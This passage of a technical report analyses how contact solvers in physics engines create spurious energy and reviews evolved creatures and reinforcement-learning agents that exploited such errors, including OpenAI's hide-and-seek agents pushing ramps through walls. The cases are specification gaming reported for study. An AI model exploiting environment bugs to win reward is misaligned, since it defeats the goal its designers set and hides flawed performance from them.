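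The following model of this effect is original, not taken from published work. It makes five assumptions:

- Gravity is off, and the rest of the body is at rest above the floor.
- The limb's joint moves freely until the limb is inside the floor, then locks before the solver computes the correction.
- The contact lies directly below the centre of mass, so the push does not turn the body.
- Restitution is zero.
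- The solver reaches the required speed exactly and has no upper limit on it.

Suppose a 0.1 kg limb enters the floor at 5 m/s. It carries 1.25 J, which its motor supplied. When the joint locks, the whole 2 kg body shares the limb's momentum and moves down at 0.25 m/s, with only 0.06 J left. The solver still requires a separation speed of β · s · 5 m/s. If β · s = 0.5, that is 2.5 m/s, and the body leaves with

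½ · 2 · 2.5² = 6.25 J

The contact has turned 1.25 J of motor work into five times as much. For a limb of mass m on a body of total mass M, the ratio is

energy out / energy in = (M/m) · (β · s)²

and the body gains energy when this is greater than 1.

The example needs a large correction fraction, because β · s can reach 0.5 only if β is at least 0.5. At β = 0.2, the body must be more than 25 times as heavy as the limb even with the deepest possible entry, so a 2 kg body would need a limb lighter than 80 g. When s = 1/2, the body must be more than 100 times as heavy, and the same 2 kg body would need a limb lighter than 20 g.

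The body still gains energy if the joint locks one step late. With β = 0.5 and s = 1, half the overlap remains when the joint locks. The solver then lifts the body at 1.25 m/s, and the body leaves with 1.56 J, a gain of 25%.

Locking the joint is harder, because at h = 0.01 s it has to transmit about 475 N to accelerate the other 1.9 kg to 2.5 m/s in one step. A motor with a realistic force limit would give way. But a joint at the end of its range can lock without a motor, since simulators commonly treat the end stop as another constraint, with no force limit. If the joint partly gives way, the solver lifts only part of the body's mass and the gain is smaller.

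A penalty spring of fixed stiffness does not have this weakness. At a given depth it stores ½ · k · d² of energy, and with a small time step it returns that amount whether the body is light or heavy. Under Baumgarte stabilization, a search process only has to find a limb that strikes and then stiffens to gain energy, and creatures that researchers have evolved in engines of this kind can easily make that movement.

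### ERP and CFM in the Open Dynamics Engine

In the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), the correction fraction is a setting called the error reduction parameter (ERP). ODE's *Manual* gives a default of 0.2 and recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8. It advises against 1 because internal approximations would still prevent the solver from removing the whole error. By default, ODE does not limit the speed of a contact correction, so the last assumption of the limb model is realistic.

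A second setting, constraint force mixing or CFM, makes a constraint soft. It lets the solver miss the required speed by an amount proportional to the contact force F:

separation speed = ERP · d / h − CFM · F

To imitate a spring of stiffness k_p with a damper k_d, a user sets:

ERP = h · k_p / (h · k_p + k_d)
CFM = 1 / (h · k_p + k_d)

In his talk *Soft Constraints*, Box2D developer Catto (2011) recalls that he first took these settings for fudge factors, then found that the formulas correspond to an implicit integration method. Such a method computes the spring force from the position at the end of the step instead of the start.

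Solving these equations for the spring's stiffness and damping, with the default single-precision CFM of 0.00001, ERP = 0.2 and h = 0.01 s, gives k_p = 2,000,000 N/m and k_d = 80,000 N·s/m. For a 1 kg body, this spring has a stiffness number of 200. The limit for the explicit penalty spring was 4, but the implicit method keeps this one stable. In the test case, the body leaves at 0.999 m/s, almost exactly the speed that Baumgarte's rule gives without softness.

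The body still pops out even though the damping is far above critical. Damping can reduce the upward push, but once the body is moving faster than the solver's target speed, the contact could slow it only by pulling, which a contact can't do.

If a user reduces h but leaves ERP and CFM unchanged, the equivalent spring gets stiffer. The user can avoid this by keeping k_p and k_d fixed and using the formulas to recalculate ERP and CFM. With k_p = 30,000 N/m and critical damping, the body in the test case leaves with 2 J at h = 0.01 s. As h shrinks, the energy rises towards a limit of 5.1 J.

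Changing the time step during a simulation also disturbs resting contacts. A body on a soft contact settles at a depth of h · CFM · F / ERP, which is proportional to the time step h. With a load of 10 N, CFM = 0.001, ERP = 0.2 and h = 0.01 s, the depth is 0.5 mm. Halving the step reduces the resting depth to 0.25 mm, so the solver pushes the body up. ODE's documentation warns that a variable step makes objects jitter and may well give them energy.

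### Time constants in MuJoCo and Rapier

MuJoCo, a simulator that many robotics researchers use, describes a contact by how quickly the overlap should disappear. Its setting solref consists of a time constant T and a damping ratio. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, a guide to using MuJoCo's solver within another physics engine, the defaults are 0.02 s and 1, where 1 means critical damping. Leaving aside MuJoCo's other softness settings, a body at depth d that moves upwards at speed v then has the acceleration

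d / T² − 2 · v / T

as long as this is positive. These are the two terms of Baumgarte's original equation.

MuJoCo's documentation argues that soft contacts are physically realistic and notes that the contact force and separation speed are both positive while the material pushes bodies apart. During that time the contact does work on the bodies, all of it spurious in the test case.

A time constant much shorter than the time step would make the correction speed very high. With T = 0.001 s and h = 0.01 s, the body in the test case would reach 500 m/s in one step. MuJoCo prevents this by raising any time constant shorter than two time steps to two time steps, unless users switch this safeguard off. With the safeguard on, the body reaches 1.25 m/s.

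The safeguard prevents instability but does not limit energy. At T = 2h, the first step gives the body a speed of d / (4h), the same as Baumgarte's rule with β = 0.25. The table compares three settings in the test case.

| Setting | h = 0.01 s | h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgarte, β = 0.2 | 1 m/s, 0.5 J | 10 m/s, 50 J |
| Time constant T = 0.02 s | 1.25 m/s, 0.78 J | 0.93 m/s, 0.43 J |
| Time constant T = 2h | 1.25 m/s, 0.78 J | 12.5 m/s, 78 J |

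With the default time constant T, a smaller time step h no longer raises the pop-out speed. It does if the user also shortens T to make contacts harder.

Rapier, another current engine, makes a similar choice, described in its *Integration parameters* documentation. Users set contact softness as a natural frequency and a damping ratio, so that it does not depend on the masses of the colliding bodies. This makes tuning easier, since one setting works for a pebble and a truck, but it also gives a heavier body a stiffer spring.

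The limb model therefore applies to these contacts too, at least in an idealized form. Suppose that a contact is critically damped, that its time constant T is the same for every mass, and that the time step is much shorter than T. A limb that arrives at speed v then sinks to a depth of v · T / e, where e is now the number 2.718. If the joint locks when the limb reaches that depth, the whole body leaves at v / e², or 0.135 · v. The body gains energy if it is more than e⁴, or about 55, times as heavy as the limb. A finer time step does not change that threshold.

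## Position correction: bodies moved out directly

A solver can move the body out of the overlap directly, instead of requiring a separation speed as Baumgarte stabilization does. Whether this adds kinetic energy depends on how the program then sets the velocity. In position-based dynamics (PBD), a family of methods from computer graphics, the new velocity is the distance the body moved during the step, including the correction, divided by h. In pure projection, the program moves the body and leaves its velocity unchanged, as Box2D does with its pseudo-velocities.

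### Velocity from distance moved

Müller, Macklin and colleagues (2020), in *Detailed Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics*, extended PBD from particles to whole rigid bodies. Leaving out rotation, each step runs as follows:

1. Store the current position as x_prev.
2. Update the velocity for gravity and other outside forces, and move the body to a predicted position.
3. Correct the predicted position until it satisfies the contacts and joints.
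4. Set the velocity to (x − x_prev) / h.

*Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the last line as the predicted velocity plus Δx / h, where Δx is the correction. The two forms are algebraically equal, but the second accumulates less rounding error. Because the correction is divided by h, a correction of 1 mm changes the velocity by 0.1 m/s at h = 0.01 s and by 1 m/s at h = 0.001 s.

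This does no harm if the overlap appears and disappears within one step. Take the 1 kg ball that is 1 cm above the floor and falling at 5 m/s, with h = 0.01 s. Its predicted position is 4 cm inside the floor, and the correction lifts it to the surface. Over the whole step the ball has moved down by 1 cm, so its new velocity is 1 m/s downwards. One step later it is at rest. A body that starts a step outside the floor and ends it on the surface cannot have moved outwards, so it gets no outward speed. (For the same reason, plain PBD can't make a ball bounce.)

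If the overlap is already there when the step begins, x_prev lies inside the floor and the whole correction counts as outward movement:

pop-out speed = d / h

In the test case, the body moves 5 cm in 0.01 s, so it leaves at 5 m/s with 12.5 J. Under ordinary gravity it would rise about 1.3 m. Baumgarte's rule gives the same speed with β = 1, and both speeds grow as the time step shrinks. Müller and colleagues recommend dividing each step into many substeps, and most of their demonstrations use 20 substeps per sixtieth of a second. With substeps of that length and without further measures, the body in the test case would leave at 60 m/s with 1,800 J.

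They had a sound reason for using substeps. When they simulated a triple pendulum with the same total amount of computation divided in different ways, 20 substeps with one solver iteration each conserved energy best, rather than one step with 20 iterations. But that setting also makes bodies that already overlap pop apart most violently.

Overlap left over from a solver that stopped too early has the same effect in the next step as a bad starting pose.

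### Replacing the derived velocity

Müller and colleagues deal with this by adding a final pass over the contacts. At each contact, the program replaces the normal velocity computed from the distance moved with the approach velocity from before the correction, reversed and multiplied by the restitution coefficient. In the test case the body was at rest before the correction, so it is at rest afterwards. They demonstrate the effect with marbles that start partly inside the wires of a track. The marbles jump off under plain PBD but stay on with the extra pass.

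The substitution applies only to contacts. When the solver pulls a joint back together, the distance the bodies move still becomes speed, reduced only by any damping the user adds.

*Crazy Fast Physics! Augmented Vertex Block Descent in Action!* (Giles, Diaz and Yuksel, 2025) describes a different remedy. Its solver also works on positions, and the physics engine Newton uses the method for rigid bodies. The paper notes that correcting the error left by an unfinished solve can add an arbitrary amount of energy. The solver therefore subtracts a fraction of the error present at the start of the step, 95% in the paper's examples, and corrects only the rest. If it corrects exactly that remainder and calculates velocity from the distance moved, the body in the test case rises 2.5 mm in the first step and leaves at 0.25 m/s.

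| Test case, kinetic energy on leaving | h = 0.01 s | h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PBD | 12.5 J | 1,250 J |
| 95% of the starting error subtracted | 0.03 J | 3.1 J |
| Contact velocities replaced | 0 J | 0 J |
| Pure projection | 0 J | 0 J |

### Projection and the free lift

Erleben describes a method of pure projection. It uses a simplified physics in which a force produces a velocity instead of an acceleration, so a body stops as soon as the push ends. The program computes the push that would separate the bodies in one step and moves them accordingly, light bodies further than heavy ones. It then returns to ordinary physics with the real velocities unchanged.

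In the last two rows of the table, the body has no kinetic energy, but it has still gained height. With gravity turned on, lifting it by d adds m · g · d of potential energy, or 0.49 J in the test case, whatever the time step. Erleben warns that this energy can later turn into speed, so that objects accelerate for no visible reason. His example is a box that the program could push out of an obstacle sideways, upwards or at an angle. Only the sideways exit leaves the potential energy unchanged. He knew of no general method that would always keep it unchanged, and recommended that corrections at least never raise it. Corrections on a flat floor can't follow this advice, because they have to push the body upwards.

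A single lift rarely matters, because a body that fell into the floor lost the same m · g · d on the way down, and the correction only puts it back where it should have stopped. A controller gains energy if it can recreate the overlap without lowering the body. The following scheme is original to this report.

A 10 kg robot stands on two of its four feet, with those legs locked. The other two feet are just above the floor. In one step their motors extend them until they are 1 mm inside it. The program found no contact at its last check, so the floor does not resist and the motors move only the light feet. The legs then lock, and the projection lifts the whole robot by 1 mm. The first two feet now hang 1 mm above the floor, free to do the same in the next step. Each lift adds

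10 · 9.81 · 0.001 = 0.098 J

and at 100 steps a second the robot receives 9.8 W and rises at 10 cm/s.

The motors don't have to power the lift because the legs extend when they aren't carrying the robot's weight. If they extended under that weight, the motors would have to supply the same 9.8 W. A shorter time step doesn't help. With a step one-tenth as long, feet moving at the same speed go a tenth as far into the ground, but ten times as often.

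On screen the robot would seem to float upwards, with its feet flickering by a millimetre or two and its motors almost idle. It could also hover if no foot carries weight between corrections, because a lift of about 1 mm then only cancels the g · h² = 0.98 mm that an unsupported body falls from rest in a 0.01 s step.

On flat ground the climb ends when the legs are fully extended. With 30 cm of travel the robot gains 29 J, and if it then folds its legs and drops, it reaches 2.4 m/s. On stairs or a ladder it could repeat the lift at every foothold. The lift requires a fixed surface. When two movable bodies overlap, Müller and colleagues divide the correction in inverse proportion to mass, which keeps the common centre of mass in place, so a robot cannot lift itself by pressing its own limbs together.

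Joints that give way would also stop the climb, because the correction would then bend the leg instead of raising the trunk. This works only if the position solver accounts for the motor's strength. In the method of Müller and colleagues, a motor is a constraint with adjustable softness, and the program can calculate the motor's torque. Limiting the correction speed would only slow the climb, while detecting the feet before they enter the floor would prevent it.

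### Ejection through the wrong face

Collision programs usually push a body out by the shortest route. If the body has sunk deep into a thin object, that route can lead out of the far side. Suppose a ball of diameter D has sunk to depth d in a plate of thickness w. To get out, it must move either d backward or w + D − d forward. Once the ball's centre passes the middle of the plate, the forward route is shorter and the push reverses direction.

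Suppose the 1 kg ball is 4 cm across and the plate is 2 cm thick. The ball arrives at 5 m/s, and its predicted position is 4 cm deep. Moving it back out would take 4 cm, but moving it out the far side takes only 2 cm, so the program pushes it through. Under plain PBD, the ball has then moved 7 cm in one 10 ms step, so it continues at 7 m/s with 24.5 J, almost twice its original energy. The earlier claim about overlaps that form during a step therefore holds only if the ball leaves through the face it entered.

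The push always increases the ball's energy by less than a factor of four. The program moves the ball to the far side only if the distance to that side is shorter than d, which is at most v · h, so the push adds less than v to the speed. Replacing the contact velocity, as Müller and colleagues do, would stop the ball, but on the wrong side of the plate. Pure projection would let it continue at 5 m/s.

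To get past the middle, the ball has to travel more than half of w + D in one step, which here takes 3 m/s at h = 0.01 s and 30 m/s at h = 0.001 s. A motor that presses slowly can't push a body past the middle if the program removes each small overlap before they add up. If the program treats a floor as infinitely deep, there is no far side for a body to be pushed out of.

In *Position Based Rigid Body Simulation*, Seabra, Fernandes and colleagues simulated a pyramid of cubes that initially overlapped by nearly half their height. Their position-based solver first lifted the bottom layer out of the ground, which drove it deep into the layer above. The shortest way to separate the two layers was now horizontal, so the solver moved the cubes sideways, and the pyramid broke apart within the first step. With shallower overlaps, the same solver separated the cubes immediately and without trouble.

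### Several contacts corrected in turn

When a solver corrects the contacts under a cube one at a time, pushing up one corner also tilts the cube and drives the opposite corner deeper into the surface below. Seabra and colleagues found that the resulting overcorrection made their pyramid of 650 cubes collapse.

A uniform plank that lands flat shows how this happens. Suppose there is no gravity and each end is 1 mm inside the floor after the prediction. Lifting the left end by 1 mm turns the plank about a point beyond its centre and pushes the right end down by 0.5 mm, to 1.5 mm. Lifting the right end by 1.5 mm then pushes the left end back down to 0.75 mm. If the solver stops here, the plank is tilted and the remaining overlap carries into the next step. Under plain PBD, after one more round of corrections, the left end is rising at 0.375 times the speed at which the plank arrived. The plank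 should have stopped, but it tips up with about 5% of its original energy, which is a spurious bounce but not a net gain in energy.

Updating the positions after every correction stops two neighbouring contacts from each removing the same overlap in full. Müller and colleagues argue that this prevents overshooting, but the plank overshoots even though the solver measures each depth afresh. Müller and colleagues also mention possible instability in tall stacks. Seabra and colleagues also tried a Jacobi solver, which computes all the corrections first and applies their average. Averaging cancels the tilts, and the pyramid stood more often, though not every time.

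### Energy in a benchmark of three engines

Seabra and colleagues compared their own implementation of the position-based method, including the extra velocity pass, with two commercial engines, Havok and the version of PhysX built into the game engine Unity. They recorded the total energy in several scenes where it should stay constant or fall.

| Scene | Position-based | PhysX in Unity | Havok |
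|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, 30 s | Steady loss | Sudden drops at collisions | Sudden drops at collisions |
| Triple pendulum, 10 s | Loss only | Least loss, but some gains | Loss only |
| Flat cuboid, 30 s | Stable, with mild gains | Rises continually | Some gains, then a large loss |

The cuboid is the most relevant of these because it repeatedly hits the ground and turns. In PhysX it bounced higher and higher. Seabra and colleagues suspect that the engine applies too much rotation when it uses an impulse both to correct the overlap and to produce the bounce. That would resemble the gain de Jong measured in Bullet, but Seabra and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They suggest that Havok detects ambiguous situations and picks the outcome with the least energy.

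The position-based method failed badly in one scene, a hanging chain of capsules with a heavy sphere at the end. With 20 substeps, a chain of 100 capsules gained negligible energy, but a chain of 500 gained a massive amount. Seabra and colleagues think that a large correction moved a capsule far in one substep and that the program turned this distance into an enormous velocity. This explanation fits the method because the errors were in joints, where the extra pass does not replace the velocity. The Jacobi version handled the 500-capsule chain better, but it was very unstable in the triple pendulum.

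The paper's conclusion that the position-based method has "no energy gains" contradicts its results for both the long chain and the cuboid. The benchmark also tested only one home-made implementation, and it plots energy curves without giving numerical values for the errors. For the deeply overlapping pyramid, it reports where the cubes went but not their energy. None of the scenes included a controller that could repeat a contact that added energy.

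Abderezaei and colleagues also did not measure the energy of a body leaving an overlap. They compared standard PBD, their improved version and MuJoCo on seven problems with known solutions, such as a box sliding down a slope. The improved version clearly outperformed standard PBD and came close to MuJoCo. But the reference solutions assume that the object stays in contact with the ground throughout, so the tests measure accuracy in sliding and turning.

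## Evolved creatures that gained energy from contact errors

In evolutionary robotics, researchers simulate a population of random creatures and score each one with a fitness function, such as the distance it travels in ten seconds. They copy the best scorers with small random changes, then repeat the scoring and copying for many generations.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes, gives the fullest account of evolved creatures gaining energy from a contact error. The creatures were soft robots that Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved in VoxCAD, which simulates bodies made of small deformable cubes called voxels. Some voxels swell and shrink rhythmically, like muscle, and others are passive.

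According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used the number of cells in a body to estimate how long a time step it could use, with fewer cells giving a longer step. Over the generations, the creatures shrank to a few cells. With the long time step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, which gave the creatures energy that their muscles had not supplied. They vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

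An upward force can't move a creature sideways, so friction must have turned the vibration into travel. In VoxCAD, a cell at rest on the floor stays put until the sideways force on it exceeds a fixed fraction of the force pressing it down. A vibrating cell grips the floor one moment and barely touches it the next. If the muscles push sideways while some cells grip the floor and others barely touch it, the creature shifts a little with each vibration. Lehman and colleagues don't describe this part of the gait, but something like this must have happened.

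The researchers made three changes to stop it:

- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, which drains energy after the push has added it.
- They raised the minimum size of a creature, which ruled out the bodies with the longest time steps.
- They adjusted the time-step calculation so that cells sank less far into the ground.

The account is a recollection, published about five years after the soft-robot paper it refers to, but it is first-hand because that paper's four authors all contributed to the collection. It includes frames of the vibrating creatures, so the behaviour is well supported. The explanation is harder to assess because the account gives no time step, stiffness or energy measurement.

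### Checking the account against VoxCAD's published rules

VoxCAD's published time-step rule does not depend on the number of cells. Hiller and Lipson set the limit from the stiffest bond between two neighbouring voxels:

h < 1 / (2π · ω), where ω = √(k/m)

Here k is the stiffness of the bond and m is the mass of the lighter voxel. Two bodies whose stiffest bonds are the same get the same time step, even if one has ten voxels and the other a thousand. This time-step rule keeps the stiffness number r below about 0.025.

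VoxCAD updates momentum before position, as semi-implicit Euler does, so the earlier limit on the energy gain of a single undamped contact applies. The floor is as stiff as the voxel touching it. If that stiffness matches the stiffest bond, the limit is about 0.6% per contact. VoxCAD also damps every bond and lets users damp collisions, and this damping would easily remove such a small gain.

A voxel could sink very little under this rule, as a test by Hiller and Lipson shows. They recorded 20,000 positions of a vibrating beam over 0.13 s, or one every 6.5 microseconds. In that time, a voxel moving at 1 m/s travels 0.0065 mm, less than 1% of the width of the beam's 1 mm voxels.

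A strong effect would need a much longer time step. At 4.4 times the published limit, r is 0.5 and one undamped contact can add 13% to the energy. At ten times the limit, r is about 2.5 and a contact can more than double the energy. If the account is right, then the simulator used another rule or other settings, or the floor was much stiffer than the bonds that set the time step.

A creature whose cells sink into the floor has not necessarily gained energy from a contact error. Hiller and Lipson acknowledge "significant floor penetration" in some cases, because a soft floor gives way under a load. If a creature sinks in under its own weight, the energy stored in the contact came from gravity.

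### Possible explanations

The simulator may have changed between Cheney's experiments and Hiller and Lipson's article, which appeared a year later and lists those experiments among the projects that used the engine. One of the three fixes altered the time-step calculation, so the published rule could be the corrected one. However, an earlier description of VoxCAD, *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012), has almost the same conclusion as the 2014 article, which suggests that the simulator changed little in between, although neither conclusion discusses the time step.

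The published rule also has a gap that small bodies could fall into. The following explanation is original and untested. When a hard voxel touches a soft one, VoxCAD gives their bond a stiffness of

2 · E₁ · E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the stiffnesses of the two materials. However hard the first voxel is, the bond is never more than twice as stiff as the soft material. But the floor under the hard voxel has the hard voxel's full stiffness. If no two hard voxels touch each other, the soft bonds set the time step, which may be too long for the hard contact with the floor.

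The table assumes that all voxels have the same mass, and ignores damping and the forces from neighbouring voxels.

| Hard material compared with soft | Floor compared with stiffest bond | r at the floor | Maximum energy gain per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.025 | 0.6% |
| 10 times as stiff | 5.5 times as stiff | 0.14 | 3.6% |
| 100 times as stiff | 50.5 times as stiff | 1.28 | 47% |

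A large body with patches of hard material has bonds between hard voxels, so its time step is short enough to keep contact with the floor stable. If the hard material is 100 times as stiff as the soft material, and the body shrinks until no two hard voxels are bonded, the time step grows by a factor of 7. An observer could think that the number of cells controlled the time step. Damping might not help, because a critically damped contact at r = 1.28 exceeds the stability limit for an explicit spring and damper.

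Voxel size also links the number of voxels to the time step, but this link cannot explain the energy. A body of the same size built from voxels twice as wide has an eighth as many voxels and twice the time step. The stiffness number stays the same, so the limit on the energy gain does too.

The muscles may also have supplied more of the energy than the account suggests. VoxCAD's collision check uses a voxel's current size, so a muscle voxel that swells on the ground presses into the floor and pushes the body up. A small creature made mostly of muscle could bounce this way through ordinary actuator work, without any contact error. The muscles would be a less likely source of the energy if the creature vibrated much faster than they cycled.

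### What the original paper reports

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes the soft-robot experiments but does not mention the exploit, the time step or ground penetration. There were 35 runs per experimental condition, each with 30 creatures over 1,000 generations. A creature's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles, reduced in some conditions by a penalty for using more material or more connections.

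They do describe a gait called "Jitter", in which a creature moves forward by bouncing its back section up and down. But creatures with this gait had long bodies, often with a large back section, unlike the few-celled creatures in the anecdote. The gait also never evolved in the runs without a penalty, where creatures used significantly more voxels than in the other conditions.

If small bodies had been gaining free energy in the published runs, they should have done well even without a penalty on size. The published results therefore probably come from runs made after the fixes, or from settings where the exploit did not work. Cheney and colleagues state they archived the evolved creatures, source code and settings. If the archive includes the version from before the fixes, someone could repeat the runs and measure where the energy came from.

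### Sims's jumpers

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of rigid blocks with motors at the joints, selecting them for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that some of the jumpers triggered a bug in the collision code. When a creature struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims fixed the bug, and the creatures then evolved other ways to move. His early swimmers gained energy from integration errors, without any contact.

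This too is a first-hand recollection, but it was published 24 years later and includes no numbers. Sims did not tell the story in 1994, but he did warn then that evolving creatures would inevitably find and use any bug that let energy leak in, even rounding errors. He added that this was an amusing way to debug a simulator but not necessarily the most practical one.

The simulator Sims described in 1994 used impulses for fast collisions and penalty springs for slow ones. It typically took between one and five time steps per thirtieth of a second, so a step could last up to 33 milliseconds. If a new overlap exceeded a set tolerance, the program went back and took a shorter step. This should have prevented deep overlaps, so Sims may have added it after seeing the jumpers, or the bug may have had nothing to do with depth. Corners are a likely source of trouble either way, because two boxes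 that meet corner to corner have no single correct contact normal, and a tiny movement can turn the direction of the push by a large angle.

One of Sims's measures of jumping was the greatest height that a creature's lowest part reached, so a single error that launched the creature could decide its score. A soft robot scored on distance traveled gains more from an error that it can repeat.

A creature can get a surprisingly high jumping score because of a mistake in the scoring rather than spurious energy. Lehman and colleagues also describe jumping creatures that Peter Krcah bred in a different simulator. He scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some tall creatures scored nearly ten times better than expected by kicking off and falling head first, which swung their feet high into the air. Gravity supplied most of the energy for this movement.

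### What self-contact can do

When two parts of a creature's body push each other apart, the forces on them are equal and opposite. A contact error can make both forces too large and so add energy, but the total momentum stays the same, so the creature's centre of mass cannot start to move without an outside force.

Suppose a creature consists of two 1 kg parts joined by a loose link, and a contact error makes them separate at 4 m/s. If the creature is floating without gravity, the parts move in opposite directions at 2 m/s each. They gain 4 J in total, but when the link pulls tight and stops them, the creature's centre of mass has not moved.

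If one part instead rests on the ground with the other on top of it, the lower part cannot move down, so the upper part leaves at 4 m/s with 8 J. When the link pulls tight, the whole creature rises at 2 m/s with 4 J left, enough to lift it 20 cm. The floor supplied the upward momentum but did no work because it did not move, so all the energy came from the contact between the two parts. Sims's jumpers could have taken off this way even if his program conserved momentum perfectly.

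A program that doesn't conserve momentum can move a creature even without ground to push against. Suppose a 2 kg body and its 0.1 kg limb overlap by 1 cm, and the program separates them by moving each one 5 mm, regardless of mass. The centre of mass shifts by 4.5 mm. If a motor pushes the limb back in at every step, the creature drifts at 45 cm/s when the program takes 100 steps a second. The mass-weighted correction that Müller and colleagues use would prevent this drift.

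Errors can also create rotation. If a program applies the two opposing forces along different lines, the creature starts to spin without any external torque, and it can use that spin to travel once it touches the ground.

According to a second-hand account from 1999, some of Sims's creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs, which worked because of a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum. This may be a separate case or another version of the jumper story.

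### A walker that pushed its legs together

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, keeps a public list of cases in which AI systems met their stated goal in an unintended way. One entry, from a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet, describes a simulated walker in the game-physics engine Box2D that slid along the ground by pushing one leg into the other. The video can't show how much energy each contact added.

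Since the legs push on each other with equal and opposite forces, the ground must have contributed to the motion here too, unless the program made a momentum error. Friction could have turned a vibration of the legs into travel, as with the soft robots. Position correction is another possible explanation, though this is again this report's own untested idea. Friction acts on real velocities, so it does not resist the movement that Box2D's pseudo-velocities produce.

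Suppose a creature consists of only two equal legs, which overlap by 2 mm. The correction moves the left leg 1 mm left and the right leg 1 mm right. The motors then pull the legs together again, this time against friction. If the left foot carries most of the weight, it stays in place while the right foot slides 2 mm left. Both legs are now 1 mm left of where they started and again overlap by 2 mm. At 60 cycles per second, the pair would travel at 6 cm/s.

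In this scheme the correction adds no kinetic energy, and the motors supply the energy lost to friction. The contact error moves the walker farther, but the simulation creates no energy.

### Creatures that exploded

Errors can also tear an evolving creature apart. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 with a commercial physics engine, MathEngine, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. The engine handled joints and contacts with a constraint solver and Baumgarte stabilization. Their usual time step was 0.05 s, five times as long as in most of the examples above.

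Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces at the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements that were too violent for the engine to simulate at the time step used. Numerical errors built up until the solver failed and the body parts flew off in random directions, which Taylor and Massey call exploding. They wrote about it soon after the experiments, so their account is more direct evidence than a later recollection. However, it describes a general failure of the solver, not a gait powered by contact.

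Contact was probably not the main cause. At this time step, Baumgarte stabilization pushes bodies apart fairly slowly for a given overlap depth. With a correction fraction of 0.2, the 1 kg test body 5 cm inside the floor would leave at only 0.2 m/s. The joint motors are a more likely cause. Each one worked like a spring and damper that pulled the joint towards a target angle. By the stability limit r = 4, an undamped explicit spring acting on 1 kg becomes unstable above 1,600 N/m at a time step of 0.05 s, compared with 40,000 N/m at 0.01 s.

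Taylor and Massey added checks to remove these creatures. They stopped testing a creature if it triggered too many of the engine's warnings that the simulation was close to failing, or if it showed signs of having exploded, such as very high speeds. These checks catch violent failures, but a creature that gained a little energy at each footfall could pass them. Taylor and Massey later found that MathEngine and other engines they used, including Havok, all had some weaknesses in stability, and they concluded that evolution would almost inevitably run into them.

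In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players trained robots that evolved while the game was running. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the game's developers, recall that during development the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. They attribute this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine but do not describe it. If the engine corrected overlaps by moving the robots upwards, each wiggle could have raised them without the work that climbing normally takes, as in the example of the robot that climbs by pushing its feet into the floor. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

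## Reinforcement-learning agents and overlapping bodies

In reinforcement learning, a program controls a simulated body, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts its controller, called a policy, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In one well-known case, policies exploited contact errors in a game of hide-and-seek between two teams. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained both teams at OpenAI in the MuJoCo simulator (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders earned a reward of 1 while they all stayed out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents were spheres that could push themselves horizontally, turn, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place.

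The seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls and into the hiders' shelters, so it helped the hiders to get rid of the ramps. The hiders usually dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them. But according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), they also learned to remove a ramp from the arena altogether by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, until it went through the wall. The seekers also found a ramp exploit. Packt Hub's summary of the results reports that they learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward.

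The evidence for both ramp exploits is anecdotal. OpenAI introduced them in a blog post, remarking generally that agents often exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways. In the paper, Baker and colleagues mention only that agents exploited "inaccuracies of the physics simulations". They give the length of an episode, 240 steps, but not the physics time step or the speed of a launch. None of these accounts attributes the launch to the correction of an overlap.

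A ramp can be pushed through a wall without creating any energy. Once the ramp is past the middle of the wall, the shorter way out is on the far side, as with the ball and the thin plate in the section on position correction. The hiders supplied the push and benefited from the ramp being gone.

The launch may not need spurious energy either, because a ramp turns horizontal motion into vertical motion. An agent that reaches it at 5 m/s can rise about 1.3 m on its kinetic energy, and higher if it keeps pushing on the way up. An overlap between the ramp, the wall and the agent could also have added energy. Checking this would require comparing the height of the launch with the agent's speed and the work done by its motor.

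Baker and colleagues do explain a third trick, which they call box surfing. A seeker climbed onto a box, grabbed it and pushed itself along, and the box moved with it. This worked because the agents' movement force acts whether or not they are touching the ground, whereas a real runner has to push against something. But an energy account would treat the work done by this force as motor work, so box surfing would not show up as a violation of energy conservation.

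Agents train for so long that they are likely to come across rare errors. With the standard settings, the hiders took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to learn to lock the ramps away.

Strange motion alone does not prove a contact error. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated humanoid that other researchers trained to find as many different gaits as possible. After the researchers removed a rule that ended the episode when the humanoid fell, it dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor. Ordinary work by the hip motors can explain this motion, though on screen the body might seem to be drifting on spurious energy.

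### Peg insertion with overlap information

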